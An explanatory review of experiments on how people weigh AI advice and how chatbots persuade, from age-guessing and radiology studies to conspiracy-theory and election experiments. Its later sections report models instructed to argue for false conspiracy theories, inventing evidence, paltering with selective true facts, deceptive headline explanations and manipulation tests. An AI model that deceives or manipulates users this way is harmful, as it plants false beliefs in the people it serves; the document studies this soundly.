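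If the evidence view is right, people who know how accurate the two chatbots are should change their beliefs much more in response to the second, more accurate one. If they change their beliefs equally for both, or more for the one that writes more smoothly, they are responding to something other than evidence, as people who hold the covert-influence view suspect. The result matters less for the small-effects view, but if people give AI advice too little weight, that is one more reason for the advice to have small effects.

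### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, the economists Matthew Kovach, Daniel Martin and Gerelt Tserenjigmid measured this by asking 377 Americans to judge ages from 160 photographs of faces. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", which determines the message a person receives when a claim is true and when it is false.) For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21 when the photograph was taken. An "AI Assistant" then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could change their answer. This produced 60,252 pairs of answers from before and after the advice (priors and posteriors). A bonus depended on one randomly chosen answer, from either before or after the advice, so participants had reason to take both seriously.

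The AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Participants' answers were on the correct side of 50 per cent in 62 per cent of cases before they saw its advice and 66 per cent after. Even with the advice, 91 per cent of participants were right less often than the AI, so they would have done better by copying it.

The researchers told 188 participants how accurate the AI was and told the other 189 nothing. According to the paper's text, the informed group learned that the AI correctly classified 83 per cent of people over 21 and 70 per cent of those under 21. These rates give "Over 21" a likelihood ratio of 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8, and "Under 21" a ratio of 0.17/0.70, or about 1/4.

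Participants who were nearly certain that a person was under 21 raised their estimates much more than these ratios justify when the AI disagreed. Those who put the probability that the person was 21 or older at 0.10 or lower had an average prior of 0.025. Bayes' rule would raise that to about 0.07, but their average answer rose to 0.318, which would require a likelihood ratio of about 18.

Participants adjusted their estimates too little elsewhere on the scale. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of 0.70 should rise to about 0.87 when the AI's answer is "Over 21", but participants with priors above roughly 0.62 hardly changed their estimates on average. Those with priors between 0.40 and 0.50 raised their estimates by 8 points, when the rule would have added about 24.

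Participants kept their original answer in 79 per cent of cases, and 32 people never changed an answer. The average of 0.318 therefore probably combines many people who did not move with some who changed their answers a lot.

### How far Bayes' rule is a fair standard here

The averages pool the informed and uninformed groups. Uninformed participants had to guess the likelihood ratio, so Bayes' rule does not give a single right answer for them. But the two groups behaved similarly. After "Over 21", informed participants stopped changing their estimates at priors above about 0.59, and uninformed participants at priors above about 0.64. A reasonable guess about the AI's accuracy would not explain the large jumps. Uninformed participants estimated afterwards that the AI had been right 67 per cent of the time. If it were equally accurate for both age groups, the likelihood ratio would be about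 2, which would raise a prior of 0.025 only to 0.05.

The calculation of the 2.8 ratio also assumes that, among people in the same age group, the AI's answer is independent of how old the person looks to the participant. But the AI and the participant judge the same photograph, and a 19-year-old with a full beard may mislead both. The AI's agreement is then weaker evidence than its hit rates suggest. How much its disagreement should count depends on how accurate it is on faces that mislead people, which participants didn't know. If it were nearly always right about those faces, a jump from 0.025 to 0.318 could be correct.

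Kovach and colleagues tested whether the overlap between what people and the AI saw could explain participants' answers. They estimated how the AI's recommendations varied with participants' priors and applied Bayes' rule to those estimates. This reduced the average squared error of the predicted answers only slightly, from 0.0548 to 0.0530, so the overlap explains little of what participants did.

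A better defence of the large jumps is that participants' first answers were poor. The median participant's priors had an average squared error of 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Many participants were clearly too confident, and they typically took about four seconds to give a first answer. Someone who is almost certain after four seconds can reasonably wonder whether she should have been so sure when an AI contradicts her. Applying Bayes' rule to her stated probability of 0.025 makes no allowance for that doubt. But this defence doesn't apply to people near the middle of the scale, who had little confidence to correct and still moved only a third as far as they should have.

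### Three models of the revisions

The researchers compared three rules that might describe what participants did. The first is a distorted form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = c × (likelihood ratio)^a × (prior odds)^b

If a, b and c are all 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, people give the recommendation less weight than it deserves. The best-fitting values were 0.51 for a, 0.78 for b and about 1.15 for c. Because the rule works on odds, it allows only small changes in probability near 0 and 1, but participants moved most there.

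Under the contraction rule, people mix their prior with a fixed target:

posterior = w × prior + (1 − w) × target

After the AI answered "Over 21", the fitted target was 0.85 and the weight on the prior was 0.70. Someone who started at 0.025 would rise to about 0.27, a big jump because the target is far away. But someone who started at 0.95 would drop to 0.92, even though the AI agreed with her.

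Under inertial updating, people treat the recommendation as a condition that their belief should meet. "More likely Over 21" means a probability of at least 0.50. Someone already at 0.70 stays there, while someone at 0.025 moves part of the way to 0.50. In the best fit, people moved 56 per cent of that distance. A second version estimates the cut-off from the data, since some people may take "more likely" to mean 0.60 or 0.70. The fitted cut-off for "Over 21" was 0.68, and people moved 41 per cent of the distance to it.

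The table uses the fitted values to show what each rule implies after "Over 21". To calculate the error, the researchers fitted each rule to 70 per cent of the data and predicted the rest, and they repeated this 100 times.

| Rule | Posterior from a prior of 0.025 | Posterior from a prior of 0.70 | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.0548 |
| Distorted Bayes | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.0402 |
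| Contraction | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.0336 |
| Inertial updating, cut-off at 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.0336 |
| Inertial updating, fitted cut-offs | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.0330 |
| Participants' average | 0.32 | About 0.70 | |

Inertial updating fits the data best. Even its simple version, which has one adjustable number, fits as well as contraction, which has four. Ordinary Bayes' rule does worse than predicting that nobody ever changes their answer, a prediction whose error the paper's figures imply is about 0.046.

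The inertial rule does not include the AI's accuracy. An AI that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time can both output "More likely Over 21", and the condition is the same in both cases. Accuracy can make a difference only if people cover more of the distance for an AI they think is better, and participants did so only slightly. They covered 34 per cent of the distance on average, and about 3 percentage points more for every 10 percentage points of accuracy they credited to the AI. Someone who thought the AI was right 90 per cent of the time would have gone about 10 percentage points further than someone who thought it was right 60 per cent of the time, although the likelihood ratio is six times as large. Participants gave these accuracy estimates after the task, so some may have rated the AI highly because they had followed it.

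No single rule describes everyone. When the researchers sorted participants into two types, about a third were closer to distorted Bayes and two-thirds to inertial updating, each with their own cut-off. The evidence view may therefore describe a sizeable minority fairly well, though even they seem to have given the AI too little weight.

### Why stating the AI's accuracy changed little

The informed group learned at the start that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Afterwards, they estimated on average that it had been right 68 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 67 per cent guessed by people who had been told nothing. The information therefore barely changed their beliefs about the AI's overall accuracy, and they had little reason to answer differently.

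The information did have some effect on narrower beliefs. The informed group thought the AI's "Over 21" advice was right 71 per cent of the time, while the uninformed group thought it was right 65 per cent of the time. The true figure was 73 per cent. Yet the informed group didn't follow that advice noticeably more than the uninformed group did.

What the informed group saw in each round is also uncertain. The paper's text gives the hit rates of 83 and 70 per cent, but its screenshot of the pop-up message has different figures: 73 per cent of the people the AI called "Over 21" were over 21, as were 20 per cent of those it called "Under 21". Both pairs of figures can be true of the same AI, but a participant who reads "73 per cent" may take it as the answer for the face in front of her, a mistake that a hit rate does not invite. If the screenshot is right, the experiment doesn't show what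 people do with hit rates.

Even a participant who understood the figures perfectly could not tell from an overall accuracy rate how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her about a face she feels sure of. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need this kind of information about the specific case, such as which features led to the recommendation, before they can give the recommendation the right weight.

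### Radiologists and a good AI

People guessing ages for a small bonus may not try very hard. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays with and without an AI model's predictions, which gave a probability for each condition. Before starting, the radiologists saw figures on the model's past performance and 50 examples of its output. The researchers judged accuracy by comparing each diagnosis with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

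By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their errors by 4 per cent.

The researchers fitted a distorted form of Bayes' rule to the radiologists' estimates and found that the radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.26. These weights are exponents, so a prediction that should have multiplied a radiologist's odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. Distrust does not explain this well, because only 16 per cent of the radiologists described the AI as inaccurate in the closing survey.

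Giving good advice too little weight wastes some of its value, but it does not by itself make anyone less accurate. A radiologist who moves a quarter of the way in the right direction still becomes more accurate. The AI failed to help because the radiologists also treated its prediction as an independent opinion, although it had examined the same X-ray.

If one patient in ten has a certain condition and the AI gives a particular patient a 30 per cent chance of having it, that prediction is evidence for the condition to someone who knows nothing else about the patient. The likelihood ratio is nearly 4. But a radiologist who has already noticed the faint shadow that led to the AI's prediction should learn much less from it. If the shadow had already worried her, the prediction may even be a reason to lower her estimate. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when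 the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 per cent, although correctly combining the two readings would have lowered them. Radiologists became less accurate when the AI's predictions were uncertain and more accurate when it confidently predicted that a condition was absent, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that correctly combining the AI's predictions with the radiologists' own readings would have been more accurate than using the AI alone. Weighing AI advice by its reliability is therefore harder than it sounds, because the right weight depends on both how often the AI is right and how much it adds to what a person already knows.

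Unlike the people guessing ages, the radiologists could see how confident the AI was about each case, so they could adjust their estimates more when it was confident than when it was unsure. That may be why the distorted form of Bayes' rule describes them reasonably well. But when Kovach and colleagues reanalysed the same data, they found signs of the pattern they had seen in their own experiment. Radiologists changed their estimates most when a confident AI contradicted an extreme estimate, and less when their own estimate was near the middle.

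### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have disagreed for about a decade over whether people trust algorithms too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when it had done better than a human forecaster, a pattern they called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The Japanese students who gave ChatGPT's estimates nearly twice the weight of other students' estimates are a later example. Both terms describe how people treat advice from a machine relative to advice from a person, not whether they give it the weight its reliability warrants. A radiologist might trust an AI more than she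 trusts a colleague and still give its advice too little weight.

### Labels

If people weigh advice by how reliable its source is, the same text should persuade them more when they think it comes from a more reliable source. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The language model GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

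Gallegos and colleagues tested messages labelled as written by AI or by a human. They chose policies on which people have weak opinions, which should have made it easier for a label to have an effect. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92 per cent of the participants who saw a label believed it. Messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more).

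Boissin and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about equally well whether participants thought they were talking with an AI tool or a human expert.

These results do not show that people ignore reliability, because both labels described an expert and neither gave a track record. If participants thought a policy expert and an expert AI were about equally trustworthy, they were right to respond to both in the same way. The messages also contained arguments, which readers can assess to some extent regardless of who wrote them. The experiments do show that a label such as "AI-generated" does little to change how much people believe a message, which is consistent with the failure of warnings in the co-writing experiments.

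### A bad track record

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants much stronger grounds for distrust. Their three experiments used everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who will pay $300. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to generous.

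The first experiment, with 189 people in the UK, compared labels again. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice, and the label made no significant difference. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 compared with 51.1 for GPT-4o, but a gap that small would justify only a small difference in persuasion.

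In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI for advice on problems of their choice. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them advice that looked useful but wasn't. One participant asked how to handle teammates who don't do their share of a group project, and the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38.

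Everyone then read AdviceAI's advice about one of the dilemmas, which was the same sensible text whichever version they had used. The useless version's terrible record reduced its influence little or not at all. With the useful version, the direction of the advice made a difference of about 24 points to how people's answers changed. With the useless version, the estimated difference was 5 points larger, though given the margin of error it could be up to about 5 points smaller than with the useful version.

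The result is evidence against the idea that people weigh a source by its track record, but it leaves open whether they were judging the arguments themselves. Someone who did might behave the same way, since a good argument is still good when it comes from a bad adviser.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

The third experiment by Landes and colleagues tested whether the reasons given for the advice mattered. After using the good version of AdviceAI, 663 people read one of three kinds of selfish advice. Some got the original arguments. Others got a recommendation without reasons to sell the laptop for more money, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest got the same recommendation with absurd reasons, including that laptops are known to become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels approve of the sale.

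The bare recommendation made answers 6.9 points more selfish. The original arguments moved people about 3 points further on average. That difference was not significant, though a larger experiment might confirm it. The absurd reasons made answers 6.9 points more generous, which the researchers had not predicted.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the chatbot one answer at a time. They check whether an answer seems good enough, and they move towards its recommendation unless something is obviously wrong with the answer. The chatbot's arguments seem to have added little to the effect of the bare recommendation, which is a serious challenge to the evidence view.

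But the dilemmas are a poor test of arguments in general. Selling a laptop for $300 obviously brings in more money than selling it for $200, and even the bare recommendation repeated both prices, so the longer advice told participants little they couldn't have thought of themselves. By contrast, a believer in a conspiracy theory about the World Trade Center may never have heard the reply to her point about steel. When Costello and colleagues stopped a chatbot from using facts in conversations with such believers, its effect fell by about two-thirds. People may defer when they already know the main considerations and still respond to reasons that are new to them.

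### Arguing back

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model tried to change participants' minds on matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some participants thought they were talking with a chatbot, and others thought they were talking with another participant. Those who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

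In pilot studies, participants rated an AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it had no real opinion, or that its position was hard-coded. Tomaino infers that they saw little point in trying to persuade it, and that defending their own position less made them more open to the opposing one.

If that explanation is right, people respond wrongly to the supposed stubbornness of AI. If an adviser would recommend evening exercise whether or not it was better, its recommendation alone should not change anyone's mind. The adviser's arguments may still have merit, but someone who never raises an objection has less chance to find out how good they are.

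The result also conflicts with the experiments in which labels made no difference. Participants in the studies by Gallegos and colleagues and Landes and colleagues read a finished text and couldn't argue with it, which may explain the conflict. But it doesn't explain the result from Boissin and colleagues, whose participants did have conversations. Perhaps people who believe a conspiracy theory defend it no matter who challenges it, while few people care enough about when to exercise to argue with an AI.

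### Detail and tone

Wu and colleagues varied how detailed the AI's answers were and how confident they sounded. Less detailed answers had one source and one key fact, while more detailed ones had at least two of each and at least two statistics. Some answers had hedges such as "I'm not sure", some had emphatic words such as "undoubtedly", and some had a neutral tone. The researchers told the language model to change only the tone, so the hedged and emphatic answers to a question contained the same information.

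Detailed answers in a neutral tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic answers also moved people along the scale but led fewer of them to switch sides. When answers were hedged, participants were more likely to move away from the AI's side. By default, the model used the most persuasive tone, writing without words such as "might" or "possibly".

Detail is a reasonable cue if it gives people something to check. At least in the past, an answer that named two sources was harder to fake than one that named none. But half of the tasks in this experiment concerned opinions, and the language model could produce a detailed answer for either side of any of them. For those tasks, as in the policy experiments, a longer list of facts did not indicate a better case.

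Tone is a useful cue only when it correlates with accuracy. The AI was always right in the fact-checking tasks, so participants who discounted its hedged answers were worse off for it. They had no way to know this, and the cue would have helped them with most human advisers. It can also help with AI. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of doubt made people rely less on an AI's incorrect suggestions. A developer could therefore help people by training a model to hedge when it is likely to be wrong, rather than to sound equally sure every time.

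### How far people track reliability

People adjust to an AI's reliability, but far less than Bayes' rule requires. Participants in the age experiment moved slightly further towards the AI's answer if they thought the AI was accurate. The radiologists moved towards an AI that was better than most of them, but not nearly far enough. The clearest effects came from whether the answer contradicted a firm first impression, contained something absurd, gave several facts and sources, or expressed doubt. Stated accuracy, a record of silly advice and the name of the author had little or no detectable effect.

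This result is mixed for the evidence view. People have good reason to reject advice that mentions fortune-telling squirrels and to be more impressed by an answer with sources. But a developer can change how an answer looks without making the system more accurate, so people who judge by the answer alone will trust a polished, unreliable system too much.

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how accurate the AI was. Participants in the age experiment and in the one on detail and tone never found out whether it had been right. When people can learn how accurate an AI is, as in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, they adjust, but too little. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix her code gets that kind of feedback within minutes, but someone who asks it about immigration or the causes of a war may never get any.

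## Whether AI persuasion favours true beliefs

People who can't check a chatbot's track record have to judge its claims by the answer itself. If they are good at recognising strong evidence, an AI should persuade them more when it argues for something true, because true claims usually have more and better evidence. But if they respond to anything that looks like evidence, such as names, dates and statistics, an AI that makes these up should be just as persuasive.

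Both predictions fit a loose form of the evidence view, since in both cases people change their minds because of what the AI presents as facts. But only the first gives any reason to expect AI persuasion to make beliefs more accurate. The 2024 conversations with conspiracy believers can't show which prediction is right, because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory, using claims that were nearly all true.

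### Arguing for and against the same theories

In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Using undecided people makes the comparison fair, because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways.

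The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the researchers allowed it to invent evidence for whichever side it argued. Average belief started at about 55, rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these effects did not differ significantly. A person whose credence moved by these amounts would have treated the case for the theory as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and the case against it as evidence with a ratio of about 1/1.6. Yet an AI fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories in the four experiments false and only 2 per cent true.

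Participants also preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 for strength, compared with 3.84 for the chatbot that argued against it, and said it told them more that was new to them. They thought the two were about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but slightly more after the misleading one. People who are unsure about a theory have probably already heard the official account, which may be why the case for the theory seemed newer to them.

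Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth, a difference that the averages do not show. Among people whom the AI tried to argue out of a theory, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those it tried to argue into one. Costello and colleagues think truth may have an advantage when people change their minds a great deal. But the scale may explain part of the gap, because when the average starting point is 55, more people have room to fall by 40 points than to rise by 40.

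People also gave up their new false beliefs easily. After the experiment, the researchers told everyone who had talked with the misleading chatbot that it had probably given them false information. A second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

The correction worked, but under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, addressed exactly what the person had just read, and followed an admission that the first chatbot had misled them. People who pick up a false belief from a chatbot at home seldom have any of these advantages. Even people who are corrected may keep some of the false belief, as Kidd and Birhane would expect. Among people who were misled and then corrected, belief in the theory ended 5.8 points below where it started, compared with 12.1 points below for those who heard only the case against it. The comparison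 is rough, because the correction rebutted particular claims, while the chatbot arguing against the theory could attack all of it.

### Limiting the AI to true claims

The second experiment used GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards, which made almost no difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97 per cent of the conversations in which the researchers told it to. In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the results of all three experiments, counting a claim as false if an AI fact-checker with web access rated it below 40 out of 100.

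| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief (points) | False claims when arguing against it | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 26.5% | +13.6 | 11.8% | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | 4.5% | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | +4.6 | 4.0% | −11.0 |

The truth instruction removed well over half of the effect of arguing for a theory and did not detectably change the effect of arguing against one. In 14.8 per cent of the conversations in which the AI was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI argued for the theory but was less persuasive than without the instruction, raising belief by roughly 8 points.

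Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the conversations in which the AI didn't argue its assigned side, but their figures suggest that the weaker arguments mattered slightly more. The weaker arguments account for about 4 points of the drop (from 11.9 to about 8), and the AI's failure to argue its side accounts for about 3. The researchers did not register this experiment separately in advance and call its results exploratory, but the difference between 4.6 and 11.0 points is too large to put down to chance.

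Participants in the third experiment had no better means of spotting falsehoods than those in the first two. Their beliefs shifted less because a false theory has less evidence behind it when nobody can make any up. The average number of checkable claims per conversation hardly changed, from 12.6 in the second experiment to 12.0 in the third, although these averages cover both sides and the number for the false side may have fallen further. People therefore seem to have responded to how well the claims supported the theory as well as to how many there were, which gives some support to the evidence view. They can apparently judge how strongly a claim would support a conclusion if it were true, but they can't tell during a conversation whether it is true.

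The AI could still raise belief in false theories with true statements. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues looked at the quarter of the misleading conversations in which the AI's claims were most accurate. Belief in the theories rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the first two experiments and by 5.1 points in the third. They call misleading people with true statements "paltering". For example, an AI could truthfully say that a third tower at the World Trade Center collapsed on 11 September 2001 although no plane had hit it, but leave out that falling debris had started fires which burned there for hours.

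Paltering misleads people through a selection of true statements, as the feed with ten burglary stories does. An AI arguing that a conspiracy exists can present the few facts that fit and leave out the rest, and a fact-checker who checks every line will find no false statements.

### Explanations and fact-checks of headlines

If people can judge how well a reason supports a conclusion but not whether the reason is true, they should accept a false explanation when its reason supports its conclusion and reject it otherwise. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 589 Americans. Participants rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI label each headline true or false, and could then change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants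 saw only the labels, and others also saw short explanations generated by the language model GPT-3.

One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a reproductive health organisation, was planning an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and the deceptive explanation supported it with details of a national bus tour. Wrong AI labels without explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding explanations raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. But when the explanation for a false headline didn't logically support the verdict, people believed the headline 0.35 points less than when it did. For true headlines that the AI called false, the logic of the explanation made no significant difference.

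Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or stir more emotion. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the wrong direction. Someone who correctly rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point when the AI agrees with her, but down by three when it disagrees. If most first ratings were on the correct side of the scale, the AI's wrong verdicts would produce larger changes even if people found them no more convincing. The result is poor evidence that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones.

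The results above come only from headlines, but the researchers also tested general knowledge, and their examples show how easily mistakes get into such material. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, lists as true the statement that an aircraft's black box is black, and gives as a deceptive explanation that the box is bright orange. Flight recorders are in fact orange, so anyone who accepted this explanation ended up with a correct belief.

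An AI can also mislead people without anyone telling it to. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks written by an early version of ChatGPT. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the true headlines true, called four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

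ChatGPT's fact-checks did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, the share of people who believed it fell by 12.75 percentage points. When its output expressed uncertainty about a false headline, the share who believed it rose by 9.12 points. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly because participants believed more of the true ones.

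DeVerna and colleagues count both changes as harmful, and both did lead away from the truth. But a reader who knew ChatGPT's record would have had good reason to make them. ChatGPT gave an "unsure" verdict on 65 per cent of the true headlines and 10 per cent of the false ones, so that verdict had a likelihood ratio of 6.5 in favour of the headline being true. Of the 15 headlines with this verdict, 13 were true. Participants didn't know this, and the verdict did not detectably raise their belief in those 13, so they seem not to have guessed it. Hardly anyone would treat "unsure" as a sign of truth without seeing the figures.

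The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because that version of ChatGPT recognised so few true headlines. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the AI was always right about facts, and participants became more accurate by moving towards its answers.

### Persuasion and accuracy in politics

Many political questions have no true side, but researchers can still check the claims made about them. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They then rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, using an AI fact-checker that they had tested against professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate.

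In this study, using a larger model or tailoring messages to the individual made a chatbot only slightly more persuasive, though many people worry about both. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved opinions about 1.6 points further. Giving the model information about the participant, such as their initial view and their reasons for it, added only 0.4 points on average. Changes to a model's later training and instructions often had larger effects, and most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

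| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 lower in the most persuasive models |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
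| Training the model to imitate earlier persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |

The last two rows describe models that their developers publish for anyone to modify. A model small enough to run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when the second model chose its replies.

Persuasive models were less accurate partly because they made more claims. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, of which 78 per cent were accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". He is also quoted in Science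 News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*) as saying that lies are not more compelling than truth.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested that last point by telling one model to use made-up information. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts. But its share of inaccurate claims was only 2.5 percentage points higher, so the comparison could hardly have shown an effect of lying. They found better evidence across all the versions they tested, where inaccurate claims did not make a chatbot more persuasive once they allowed for the total number of claims. Their later contests between AI and expert persuaders support the same conclusion, since accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

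So false claims seem to make a chatbot neither more nor less persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version, and would make 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6. Because 29.7 per cent of those claims would be inaccurate, a participant would hear about 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, with no way to tell them apart. From the average version she would hear about five accurate claims and one inaccurate one.

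A developer can avoid some of this loss. Training on earlier persuasive conversations made models nearly 5 points more accurate without making them less persuasive, and among models that the researchers had trained in the same way, larger ones were more accurate. But a newer and larger model isn't always more accurate. In one experiment, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about 13 points more than for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released over two years earlier.

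Telling a chatbot to be truthful may also work better for one side than the other. In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections, with instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

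In the United States, 2,306 people rated their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a chatbot for about six minutes. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports that the chatbot arguing for Harris moved Trump supporters almost four points towards her, and the one arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters less. In Canada and Poland, where roughly 1,500 and 2,100 people took part, people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by about ten points. The largest shifts, of 10 to 14 points, were among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that about a third of the effect on candidate preference remained a month later.

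The chatbots made mostly accurate claims, but those arguing for right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries, whichever language model the researchers used. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models may have better information about one side than the other. The pro-Trump chatbot persuaded fewer people, but the experiment can't show whether its lower accuracy was the reason, because the two chatbots targeted different voters and Harris supporters may have been harder to persuade.

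Although the researchers measured preferences, voters on both sides can also pick up false beliefs about taxes or crime from these conversations, and those who talked with the less accurate chatbots will have picked up more. A developer can cause this unintentionally by giving every chatbot the same honest instructions and not checking the results for each side.

### What depends on the developer

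In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues compared models from four developers. They assigned each of 1,272 people to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Grok 4, which were among the most advanced models at the time. All four had their normal safeguards, and the researchers again gave them permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for a conspiracy theory.

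| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of these conversations and refused the task in another 15.6 per cent. As a result, people who talked with it believed the theory less afterwards, although the researchers had instructed it to increase their belief. The other three models followed the instruction, and on average they were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. When they argued against a theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points.

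Among those three, the model with the smallest share of false claims raised belief the most. This fits the finding that falsehoods add no persuasive power of their own, though three models that differ in many ways can't show that lying backfires. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) is also consistent with that finding. It tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In some conversations the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics, and in others they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how successful it was. A developer who forbids lies and tricks may therefore lose little persuasive power when the model is arguing for something true.

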